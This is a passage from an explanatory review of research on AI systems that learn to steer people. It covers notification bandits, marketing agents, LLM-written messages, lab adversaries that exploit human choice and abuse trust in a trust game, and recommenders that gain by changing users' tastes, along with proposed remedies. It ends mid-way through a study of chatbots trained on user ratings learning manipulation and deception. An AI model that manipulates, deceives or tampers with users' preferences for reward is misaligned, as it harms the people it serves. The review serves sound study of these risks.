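HeartSteps had too few participants to show whether learning beats simpler methods. Google tested this in 2024 on users of its Fitbit activity tracker. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 13,463 people to four groups. One group received no messages, and the other three received one a day from the same collection. The messages were chosen at random for one of these groups, by a fixed rule based on a survey of what kept each person from exercising for another, and by a contextual bandit for the third. The bandit picked one of six themes and morning or afternoon delivery. Its reward was the change in a person's steps over the next 24 hours relative to their usual level, so moving a walk from five o'clock to three would not raise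 the reward.

After exclusions, mostly for missing data or for walking too much at the outset, 7,711 people remained.

| Bandit group compared with | Extra steps a day, month 1 | Extra steps a day, month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | +296 | +210 |
| Random messages | +218 | +147 (not significant) |
| Messages by fixed rule | +238 | +135 (not significant) |

Messages chosen at random or by the fixed rule had no detectable effect compared with no messages. In the first month, about 218 of the 296 extra steps therefore came from learning which message to send and when, rather than from simply sending one. The fixed rule did badly partly because it sent many suggestions that depended on people having pavements or stairs nearby. By the second month, the main comparisons the researchers had chosen in advance were no longer significant, so the effect may have been fading here as well. Participants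 were 86% women, and all already owned a tracker.

In an exit survey, 78% of respondents in the bandit group said they would recommend the messages to friends, compared with 74% in the group that got random ones. These answers are weak evidence because only 28% of participants replied, and almost half of the respondents who had received no messages also said they would recommend them.

Other studies of such prompts show similar results. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, a systematic review, pooled four trials and found an average gain of 534 steps a day, but the plausible range was from a loss of 79 to a gain of 1,147. Four of seven micro-randomized trials that measured steps found that prompts had an immediate effect.

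### Agents that run marketing campaigns

Commercial systems now choose much more than the template. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) examines software agents that wrote to lapsed users of a large delivery app. Marketers supplied greetings, offers and tones of voice. For each user, the agents combined these into a message and chose the hour, day, frequency and channel (push notification, email or text message). Like HeartSteps, the agents used a form of Thompson sampling. Their reward combined app opens, signs of interest in buying and completed purchases, with weights that the system also learned.

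The trial covered 8.8 million users for 11 months, and a random 10% of them got the app's standard messages instead. Marketers added and refined material for the first four months, then left the agents to run alone.

| Change compared with standard messages | First 4 months, with marketers | Next 7 months, agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which the user opened the app from a push notification | +65% | +57% |
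| Days with any engagement | +2.8% | +2.4% |
| Days with a purchase or similar conversion | +0.3% (±0.24) | +0.2% (±0.27) |

The agents were very good at getting people to tap on notifications but barely changed what they bought. In the second period, the effect on purchases was indistinguishable from zero. The percentages have different bases, since notifications may account for only a small share of all visits, but the first row alone would greatly overstate the agents' influence. All three researchers work for the company that sells the system, so the modest result in the last row is more believable than the result in the first. They also found that the gains levelled off and then declined towards the end of the trial.

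The large effect on taps still matters for steering. An optimizer with millions of users can learn which combination of tone, offer and hour gets each of them to respond, and nobody has to approve the combination. But people wrote every part, so a company could still review all the words its agents might use.

### When a language model writes the message

That check gets harder when a language model writes the text. In Google's trial, language models wrote about a third of the messages, but behavioural scientists checked each one before it entered the collection. Other systems write a new message for each user. In an invented example from *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (Agrawal, 2026), a template reads "Order your favorite pizza now", while a model could mention that it is raining and that the user's usual restaurant is still open and has a new special.

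According to Agrawal's survey, PushGen, a system from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, generates several candidate messages and ranks them with a second model. The ranking favours messages that people are likely to tap and that differ from those they received recently, much as Duolingo's formula combined a score with a penalty for repetition. Agrawal reports that PushGen raised the tap rate by 14%. At the delivery company DoorDash, changing only the wording while recommending the same item reportedly raised engagement by 1.8%. Agrawal generally finds gains of 8% to 14.5% over fixed templates and 1% to 2.5% over systems that already tailored their templates well.

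These figures are second-hand and come from companies with different baselines, and the survey sometimes gets details wrong. For example, it lists Duolingo's system as a bandit for timing, but the system chose the wording. The DoorDash figure is the most informative because only the wording changed, and it is one of the smallest.

Duolingo's bandit could send a guilt-inducing reminder only if a copywriter had thought of it, but a language model trained to get more taps could arrive at guilt, flattery or false urgency without anyone proposing it. Agrawal warns of messages such as "Only 1 left!" when the warehouse is full, and recommends explicit safeguards. The reward alone would not prevent such messages, because a tap on a false message counts the same as a tap on a true one.

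### Do platforms learn to send less?

Companies have a commercial reason to limit notifications. Unwanted notifications lead people to turn them off or delete the app, and Yan points out in *Push Notifications* that the company then loses that channel for good. LinkedIn and Pinterest have both published descriptions of systems for controlling how many messages they send.

In *Is now a good time?*, O'Brien, Wu and colleagues at Twitter used reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications, aiming to account for later effects. This improved user retention in an experiment on the live service. The result supports considering later effects, but a system can also improve retention by choosing better moments, without sending fewer notifications.

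Instagram provides more direct evidence on volume, although again only through Agrawal's survey. After the company added a penalty for notifications that resembled recent ones, it sent fewer notifications and people tapped on a larger share of them. This shows that fewer, more varied messages can do better on an immediate measure, but a higher rate of taps on fewer messages need not mean more taps overall. The result also provides little evidence about long-term effects. The expectation that platforms will send less when they count later rewards therefore has more support in theory than in published evidence. Even a platform that did so would hold back only the notifications that reduced users' future visits.

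## Laboratory systems trained to steer human choices

The reminder systems chose among messages written mostly by people, and they pushed users towards things many had signed up for. Laboratory experiments make it easier to test whether a system can also find weaknesses in how people decide and use them for its operator's ends. Researchers can make two options equally good, so if most people come to prefer the same one, the steering must be the reason.

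### How timing alone can bias a choice

Suppose a game has two buttons. In each of 12 rounds, the player presses one and learns whether it paid a cent, but not what the other would have paid. Each button pays in exactly four rounds. The player stays with a button until it pays nothing three times in a row, then switches.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
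| Left would pay | ✓ | | | ✓ | | | ✓ | | | ✓ | | |
| Right would pay | | | | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Player who starts on the left | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L |
| Player who starts on the right | R | R | R | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L | L |

The player who starts on the left never fails more than twice in a row and so never switches. The player who starts on the right fails three times, switches, wins at once and stays. Together they press the left button 88% of the time, though the two buttons pay equally often. If the two rows of payments swapped places, the same players would favour the right.

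The left button pays just often enough to keep a player from leaving, and the right button pays only when nobody is pressing it. The two players win four cents and three cents, although someone who knew the schedule could have won eight.

These players are easy to steer because they follow a known rule. Real people are less predictable, so placing the rewards well requires forecasting what a person will do next.

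### Practising on an imitation

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, gave the first full demonstration that a machine can learn such tactics and then use them on people. They call the steering system the adversary. It needed far more practice than live participants could provide, so they trained it on a simulated user:

1. They recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions, and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from the choices and rewards so far. The network carries a running summary of the person's history from one trial to the next. Training minimises L = −Σ log π(a), where π(a) is the probability the network gave to the choice the person actually made. A choice that the network thought 80% likely adds 0.22 to the total, and one that it thought 10% likely adds 2.30.
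2. They froze this network and let it play the part of the person. A second network, the adversary, decided the rewards or what appeared on the screen, and learned by reinforcement learning. Its own reward depended on whether the simulated user did what the researchers had specified.

The adversary was then tested on real people. In two of the three tasks, the first network used each person's choices to update its summary and passed that summary to the adversary, which could therefore respond to that individual.

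According to the paper's supplement, the imitations had only three to ten units, the small elements that store the summary. The adversary had finished learning before any of these participants sat down, and during the games it applied tactics it had already learned to each person's history. A press release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, describes the machine as gaining insights from participants' responses, which could wrongly suggest that it discovered new tactics during the games.

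| Task | People imitated | People tested | Result with the adversary | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two options | 484 | 157 | 70% chose the target option, on average | 50% if people chose evenly |
| Withholding a response | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors per person | 9.5 errors with a random order |
| Trust game, selfish adversary | 232 | 209 | Adversary earned more | Random repayments |
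| Trust game, fair adversary | 232 | 155 | Smaller gap between the players' earnings | Random repayments |

### Choosing between two options

The first task was a longer version of the two-button game. Participants chose between two squares 100 times, and after each choice they saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary tried to make people prefer one square, the target, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each.

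Dezfouli and colleagues ran the adversary against the simulated user to see how it steered choices toward the target. At first it rewarded the target steadily, until the simulated user settled on it. It then used up the other square's rewards on trials when the user was unlikely to pick that square. Meanwhile, it rewarded the target less often to save some rewards for later, and briefly rewarded it more often after the user chose the other square. When a simulated user tended to try the other square once and then go back, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after the user had left it.

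These tactics depended on an accurate imitation of the learner being steered. The researchers trained another adversary on Q-learning, a standard model in which a learner keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. That adversary led a Q-learner to choose the target option 73% of the time, but managed only 58% with the network that imitated people. The adversary trained on human data achieved 55% with the Q-learner.

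Even the matching imitation was imperfect, since the adversary got 76% from it but 70% from real people. The researchers suggest that the two groups of participants may have differed. They also warn that, more generally, an adversary pushes people into situations that seldom arise in ordinary play, where the imitation has had little data to learn from.

### Withholding a response

In the second task, participants pressed the space bar when they saw a common shape, such as an orange circle, but not when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare shape appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it could not adapt that order to individual participants because it received no information about them.

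People make more mistakes on the rare shape as the task goes on, probably because pressing becomes automatic. But if the rare shapes were all clustered at the end, people would notice and stay alert. The adversary spread them through the session and placed more of them late. This caused about two extra errors per person, an increase of 23%. The analysis excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, and mistakes did not affect pay. The effect is small, but the adversary used a single fixed way of ordering the shapes and no information about the individual.

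### Building trust and spending it

The third task was a ten-round game. In each round the participant, as investor, received 20 units and could hand over any part of them. The experimenter tripled that amount and gave it to the adversary, which returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of it. Each unit a participant kept or got back was worth a cent.

The selfish adversary's reward was the total it kept over all ten rounds of the game. If it had been trained to maximize only what it kept in the current round, it would never have repaid anything, and investors would soon have stopped investing. Over ten rounds, it learned to return a large share at first. If someone invested only 4 units in an early round, which tripled to 12, it might return 75%, or 9 units. It cut repayments sharply once investments had grown, and returned nothing in the last round.

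Nobody wrote this method into the program, though confidence tricksters have long known it. Investing tripled the money, so the adversary could gain without the investor losing. In the last round, however, anyone who still trusted the adversary lost whatever they put in.

The researchers then trained a second adversary the same way, changing only the reward so that it scored higher the closer the two players' total earnings were. It also repaid generously in early rounds when investments were low, because no repayment can balance the earnings if the investor hands over fewer than 5 units. Later it made proportionate repayments, returning about 30% of the tripled sum for an investment of 10 units, which left each player with about 20. The researchers' choice of reward therefore determined whether the system used trust to share money or to take it.

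### A contest between models and intuition

Schedules that people designed are a fairer comparison for the 70% figure in the first task than an even split, because a person who thought about the problem for an afternoon could also beat 50%. Dan and Loewenstein's open contest, the Choice Engineering Competition, provides such a comparison because it used the same task and reward budget.

Entrants could submit a fixed schedule or a program that adapted to each participant's choices. Dan and Loewenstein calculated that about 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules satisfy the rules, far too many to test on people. Some entrants used a quantitative model of how people choose to search for a good schedule, and others relied on psychological principles. The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 online workers, assigning more of them to the schedules that were doing better. Each worker received 40 cents plus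 a cent per reward, and did not know that the schedule was designed to influence their choices.

| Schedule | Basis | Adapts to the person | Choices of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaCaS, two versions | Psychological principle | Yes | 70.4% and 69.2% |
| Best fixed schedule | Quantitative model (CATIE) | No | About 65% |
| Best fixed schedule from the RaCaS team | Intuition | No | About 64% |
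| Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary (not an entry) | Trained neural networks | Yes | 70% |

In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, the organisers favour quantitative models mainly because of the results of a schedule built on CATIE, a model that combines several habits of choice, including inertia and a tendency to follow trends. That schedule also beat schedules based on Q-learning, according to Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*. Ori Plonsky, one of the organisers who wrote up the results, had helped to design CATIE.

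The verdict seems to hold only for fixed schedules. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe RaCaS, an adaptive program that outperformed every other entry, fixed or adaptive. They estimate that its two versions beat the best fixed schedule by 3 to 8 and 2 to 7 percentage points, which puts that schedule at about 65%. The evidence for models is weak even among fixed schedules. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the program's designers, reports that the team's own intuitive schedule did not differ significantly from the winning one. The team's schedule placed the target's rewards early and hid the other option's rewards on trials when people were unlikely to switch.

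RaCaS grew out of remarks from colleagues who tried the early schedules and kept saying they had worked out the logic. The designers guessed that people enjoy finding a pattern, so RaCaS rewarded every second click on the target at first, then every third, fourth and fifth, before shortening the gaps again. If the participant tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they returned to the target for good. Most of the other option's rewards appeared while the participant was following the pattern, and any left over came at the end.

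People designed every stage of this steering. The learned adversary, tested on different participants, did about as well. Machine learning therefore removed the need for a person to come up with the strategy, but did not increase influence in this task. The same method then worked on two other tasks.

RaCaS's success does not prove that people value patterns for their own sake, because the program also hid the other option's rewards, which made the target look better to anyone who judged by results. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the appeal of predictability from a feeling of control or a dislike of risk.

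They did measure how the bias affected participants' winnings. RaCaS participants collected about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have won by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 and the rest 24.6, a difference of about three cents. This fits the definition of exploitation, except that the exploitation in RaCaS was designed rather than learned. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary learned its tactics, but their paper does not compare participants' winnings with what they would otherwise have earned.

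### What carries over to real platforms

Participants had no reason to prefer one square to the other, and a wrong choice cost them a cent. Moving indifferent people from 50% to 70% is much easier than persuading a tired driver to stay out for another hour. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report a very large standardised effect of 1.16 for RaCaS. They contrast it with a meta-analysis of published nudges that put the average effect at 0.04 after correcting for studies left unpublished because they found no effect. The two figures come from very different settings, but the gap is a good reason not to expect laboratory-sized effects in daily life.

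Real users also face influences that a platform cannot detect. The simulated user in the two-square task could predict choices fairly well because almost nothing except past choices and rewards affected those choices. A driver's decision to log off, however, may depend on a child's bedtime or a better offer from a rival app. Drivers also share advice, such as the forum advice not to chase the surge, whereas each laboratory participant faced the adversary alone.

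The laboratory rules held the systems back in other ways. The systems had to reward both options equally, while a platform can offer a larger reward for the choice it prefers. They had at most a few hundred trials with each person and could not continue training on the people they were steering. A platform can interact with the same people for years and keep training on them throughout. The laboratory systems also had less data than a platform can collect. The 484 people in the first task supplied about 48,000 choices for the imitation. A more recent laboratory study, *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, used 617,871 choices, and its networks captured aspects of people's choices that basic learning models missed. Duolingo has published 200 million records of its reminders.

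A company with such records might not need a simulated user. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained a program on recordings of pairs of people playing a cooking game. They changed the scoring so that a soup counted double if the program's human partner delivered it. In the recordings, some players had left plates on counters and others had picked up nearby plates, but nobody had used a plate to steer a partner. The program combined the two behaviours by putting a plate beside its partner, who dropped an onion and served the soup.

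In another version, where tomato soup was worth more, the program blocked the way to the onions until its partner went for tomatoes. To check that the gain came from influencing people, Hong and colleagues paired their programs with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, and the advantage disappeared. They tested only ten people, and the steering raised the team's score. Still, the study shows that a system can learn a form of influence from old logs in which nobody had tried it.

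Longer exposure could weaken or strengthen the steering. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) found in *From self-interest to collective action* that default settings in a resource-sharing game changed behaviour only temporarily. The effect of HeartSteps' prompts similarly faded over six weeks.

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, found the opposite. They used the same two-stage method to train a manager that shared out a common fund among four players, who could keep their money or put some back to grow. The manager was rewarded according to the players' total takings. It learned to cut off people who gave nothing back, usually for one to five rounds, and then to tempt them back with a generous offer. In the first experiment, groups took home about 150% more than under the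 best of three hand-written rules. When 80 new groups played three games in a row, takings rose from the first game to the third under the learned manager and fell under a hand-written rule.

The players in those repeated games knew that the manager was trying to make them all as much money as possible. People who gain from being steered have a reason to cooperate more as they learn how it works. The selfish adversary in the trust game would probably have done worse in a second game with the same investors, because they would remember the first. A platform that steers people against their interests may therefore do best with newcomers, or where people cannot tell what they have lost by being steered.

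The second condition is common outside the laboratory. Participants in the two-square task never saw the rewards they had missed, and the adversary relied on that. A driver who stays in the city centre likewise doesn't see the trips the app would have offered near the airport. If a system gave good trips to drivers who were about to leave an area and poorer ones to drivers who had settled there, each driver would see only what looked like good and bad luck. These experiments do not show that any company does this, and Dezfouli called his research theoretical in the CSIRO release. A company that did would have records of what it offered and to whom. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, proposes a way to look for such schedules in logs of people's behaviour.

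## Recommenders that gain by changing their users

A recommender can change its users' tastes through what it shows them, whereas the adversary in the laboratory games steered participants without changing their goal of earning money. If the recommender's objective includes later rewards, changing a user's tastes may bring it more reward than leaving them as they were. Researchers developed this idea between 2020 and 2024, mostly with diagrams, proofs and simulated users.

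### Why a change of taste can pay

Suppose a user of a video app likes a bit of everything. Showing varied videos earns the app an average reward of 0.5 per step, where a step might be a week of viewing. The app could instead show almost nothing but true crime. The user finds this tedious at first, so the reward falls to 0.3 for two steps. By then the user has come to like true crime and is easy to please, so the reward rises to 0.8 and stays there.

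| Steps counted | Varied content | Shifting the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.0 |

Shifting the user's tastes yields less total reward than leaving them alone over three steps, because one good step does not make up for two poor ones, but it yields much more over ten. Designers don't have to program in the fact that tastes can change, because reinforcement learning can find the higher-reward sequence by trial and error, as it did for the adversary in the trust game.

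Many systems have no fixed last step and instead weight each reward slightly less than the one before it. With these figures, shifting the user increases the total weighted reward if each step's weight is more than about 63% of the previous step's.

The sums don't show whether the user is worse off, because they would be the same for someone who sat through two dull evenings of opera and then came to love it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy post at −100, but once converted he rates each further one at +100. A system that scores each post by Bob's preferences at the time will convert him whenever its horizon is longer than two steps. The original Bob would want never to see such posts, even after a conversion, while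 the converted Bob would always want to see them. Clicks create the same problem because people click according to their tastes at the time.

### Control incentives on a diagram

A causal influence diagram shows whether a system could gain by changing something. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its reward and circles for everything else, and arrows run from causes to effects. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a recommender, where the square is the choice of posts, the diamond is clicks and a circle between them is the user's opinions. One arrow runs straight from posts to clicks, because some posts attract more clicks than others. Two more run from posts to opinions and from opinions to clicks, so posts can also affect clicks by changing the user's opinions.

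To define an incentive, Everitt and colleagues use a thought experiment. Keep the posts that the best policy would show, but give the user the opinions that some other posts would have produced. If the expected number of clicks would then be different, the system has an "instrumental control incentive" on the user's opinions. In symbols, the condition is

E[U(O_d)] ≠ E[U]

where U is the reward and O_d is the user's opinions after the other posts, d. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when the arrows lead from the decision, through that variable, to the reward. If opinions had no effect on clicks, the posts might still change opinions, but only as a side effect.

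This test uses only the arrows in the diagram, so it can be applied without knowing the details of the algorithm. But someone has to know the arrows already, and they don't show how strong an incentive is. The diagram for the true-crime example is the same whether shifting the user gains two points or loses a tenth of a point.

### How a short-sighted system can act on long-term rewards

An incentive can exist without a system acting on it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and "revealed" if the learner would act on it given enough training. Giving the learner a short horizon is one way to hide the incentive to change users, but they found that this can fail.

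Their simplest test with rewards was a game in which a program either cooperates or defects in each round. Defecting raises the present reward by 0.5 but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A program that learns only from its present reward should always defect, and ordinary learners did. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that happened to cooperate had higher scores when the loop compared them, so cooperation spread. Large populations often ended up cooperating, even though each learner still learned only from its present reward.

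Some learners failed the test even without an outer loop. Q-learning also ignored future rewards, yet in three of five runs it cooperated in 80% to 90% of rounds. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly saw cooperation after cooperation, which paid 0, and defection after defection, which paid −0.5. It therefore credited its current action with the results of its previous one.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service. At each step, a reader arrived and the recommender chose the top article. Types of reader who were more loyal to the service arrived more often. Readers became more interested in any topic the recommender showed them, and their loyalty rose or fell depending on how much the article interested them. The recommender was a small neural network that learned only to predict the next click.

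With 20 learners and a selection every ten steps, predictions improved faster, and both readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps. Among learners of equal accuracy, the outer loop increased these shifts above 60% accuracy and reduced them below it. A recommender may need to predict people fairly well before it can gain by changing them.

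The researchers programmed the simulated readers to change, so the simulation is no evidence about real readers. It does show that a short training horizon offers little protection if something else selects for long-term results. A company that trains its recommender on today's clicks, but keeps whichever version has the best figures at the end of the quarter, may be running a slow outer loop that selects for those results.

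The researchers tried to remove the effect by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier actions. This largely worked in the small tests but not in the simulated news service.

### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies a system that counts later rewards. It calls tampering "learnable" if the system could raise its reward by influencing the user's opinions. A system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend, with the same training, if recommendations could not change people. The second definition matters more in practice because a system may never find an opportunity to tamper, even if one exists.

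Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a system that made 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It trained on five users. At first, the most left-wing user clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others, and the most right-wing user had the same rates with left and right swapped. They added one rule, loosely based on research into social media, that an article from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

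Suppose each right-wing article shown to the left-wing user multiplies their chance of clicking on a left-wing one by 1.1. Thirty left-wing articles at the original 40% chance would bring 12 clicks. If the system showed seven right-wing articles first, they would bring less than one click in total but raise that chance to the limit. The remaining 23 left-wing articles would then bring about 17 clicks.

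The system learned this kind of strategy through Q-learning. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, even though these got few clicks, and in the second half mainly left-wing ones. For right-wing users, it followed the same pattern with left and right swapped. Centrists, whom the rule did not affect, got articles that matched their existing tastes. The same three phases appeared with users who were not in its training data.

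Nobody programmed those phases, so this is learned steering, although the researchers supplied the weakness it exploited. The gain was also small. A simple comparison program, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the source that had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the tampering strategy even though a much less manipulative one was nearly as good. The result also suggests that a platform might lose little by forbidding such strategies, at least where the gain from them is this small.

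### Penalizing unsafe shifts

A company could try to predict how a recommender would change people before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a neural network to do this using 7,500 ten-choice histories from simulated users. The histories recorded only what each user had seen and chosen, not the user's preferences. Like the imitations in Dezfouli's experiments, the network learned to predict each next choice, but it did so by estimating the user's preferences at that moment. It could then take the user's place in tests of an unreleased recommender.

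Deciding which changes are bad is harder. Carroll and colleagues instead list a few "safe shifts" that they trust, and treat large departures from them as suspect. In one, preferences stay as they began. In the other, which they call "natural" shifts, preferences move as they would under a recommender that picks at random. They then score the items a user chose against three sets of preferences: the user's current, original and "natural" ones. The penalized recommender's reward is the sum of the three scores, so it gains little from items that only a changed user would value.

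| Average score by | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| "Natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, but its users came to choose things that were worth nothing by their original preferences. The penalty reversed that effect and reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%. The researchers describe the loss as slight. A company that depends on advertising might disagree, although the penalized system got only 8% less engagement than the short-horizon one.

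These figures come from training on the simulated users themselves. A real company would have to train and test on a learned model of its users, which is less accurate. When the researchers did this, the penalized system still did far better, with a true sum of 15.52 against 3.36. The learned model ranked the two systems correctly, but it estimated the unpenalized system's sum at 7.17, more than twice the true value, which made that system look much less harmful than it was.

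Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which users became more predictable if their tastes moved to certain points, so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to move them. They say that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Their definitions of safe shifts are also crude. A random feed is a strange standard for how tastes develop naturally, and penalizing every change not listed as safe would make the app less likely to introduce users to new interests, such as opera.

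### Ignoring effects that run through the user

Another remedy removes the reward for changing people without penalizing change itself. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks. In the true-crime example, the recommender then earns 0.3 a step for those videos, however long they continue. Ten steps of true crime earn 3.0, compared with 5.0 for varied content, so narrowing the user's taste earns less at every horizon.

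However, the model of the user soon goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who becomes interested in politics for their own reasons would still see very little political content. It also matters when the system measures a user's preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the system will keep showing him conspiracy posts. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in" in their 2024 paper.

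Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more flexible version. The designer marks some part of the world as "delicate", and the system gets no reward for effects that pass through it. In their toy example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is blocking the short route and the robot can push them into the river. An ordinary learner pushes the person in. If the person's position is marked as delicate, the robot values the short route as if the person were still standing there, which makes it worth zero, so it takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short route. A recommender built this way could follow a user's new interests but would get no reward for having created them.

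Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in Krueger's news simulation. They marked readers' interests as delicate but not readers' loyalty, since they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. Interests drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and training took less than 15% longer.

The method has practical limits. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot establish the effects that occur through a user's preferences, so a company would need a simulation or further assumptions. It would also need a way to observe those preferences, and someone would have to decide which ones are delicate. A more fundamental limit is that the method removes the incentive to change users but does not prevent changes that happen without that incentive. In the simulation, even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift in users' preferences.

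Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper compares eight objectives for AI systems that serve people whose preferences change. Each objective either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many situations the best action under it is to do nothing.

### Drift without a motive

The simplest remedy is to keep the horizon short. But the system then loses the benefits of looking ahead, such as learning that guilt-inducing reminders drive users away. Krueger's outer loop shows how long-term selection can also return unnoticed. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues argue that shortening a horizon can create other incentives to influence people.

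A short-horizon system can also change people without gaining from the change. Suppose a user clicks on 52% of cooking videos and 48% of travel videos, and the app optimises only for the next click, so it shows cooking. If each video makes the user slightly keener on cooking, the gap widens and the app keeps showing cooking. The user's taste narrows even though the app has no incentive to alter it. In the 2022 simulation, the short-horizon recommender pushed users towards the same preferences as the long-horizon one, though less strongly.

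*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) presents a model in which users can limit this drift themselves. When the platform followed a fixed rule, simulated users who kept consuming at the same rate drifted furthest from their original opinions. Those who steadily consumed less returned to their original opinions, but in the long run they got no benefit from the platform.

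The objection weakens the case for treating incentives as the whole problem, since a platform that removed every control incentive would still have to check how its recommendations affected people. But incentives still affect which changes to expect, because accidental drift can go in any direction, while a system that gains from a particular change will keep finding ways to produce it.

### A sleep reminder that kept people awake

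*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment on one of China's largest short-video apps. For a week in spring 2022, the app promoted short clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a small bonus to these clips' ranking scores for a random 10% of users, until each user had received one clip. The paper compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

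The campaign backfired, raising late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% during the week, and use remained higher for weeks afterwards. These are large increases for one extra video, particularly as the averages cover everyone assigned to the campaign, only 18% of whom received a clip, compared with 2% of the other group.

Luo and colleagues attribute the effect to what the recommender learned. Before the campaign, it had shown some users too little celebrity content to discover that they liked it. Their reactions to the clips revealed this, and the recommender kept showing them more celebrity content after the bonus had ended. If this is right, the app's staff designed a nudge to get users to go to bed, but the recommender learned from their responses how to keep them watching.

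Luo and colleagues believe the recommender discovered tastes that people already had, whereas the simulated systems gained by creating new ones. Greater interest in celebrities after the campaign could fit either explanation, since people can also acquire a taste from what they see. The experiment also didn't vary how far ahead the recommender counted rewards, so it doesn't show whether a longer horizon would have led the system to change users in ways that increased its later rewards.

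None of the studies reviewed here isolates a learned incentive to change users on a deployed platform. A company could test for one by randomly assigning people to a short-horizon or a long-horizon recommender, both drawing from the same pool of videos, then showing both groups the same random selection and comparing what they watch. Companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations, so they could run this comparison.

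## Chatbots trained on users' approval

A recommender picks from videos that already exist, whereas a chatbot writes each reply. Chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train the model to write replies that people rate highly. Paid workers usually supply these ratings, but many chatbots also let users give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users' ratings cost the company nothing and show what its customers like.

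Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from users' ratings when some users approve of replies that harm them.

### The training loop

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already been through safety training. They used a second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write about 128,000 opening situations, so that the chatbot never saw the same one twice. Each round of training had four steps:

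1. The chatbot replies to users in a fresh sample of situations.
2. A simulated user, which is another language model told to take the user's point of view, rates each reply from 1 to 10. The score is an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the simulated user gives each one. If it gives an 8 a probability of 60% and a 9 a probability of 40%, the score is 8.4.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The program ignores the rest, much as most real users never leave a rating.
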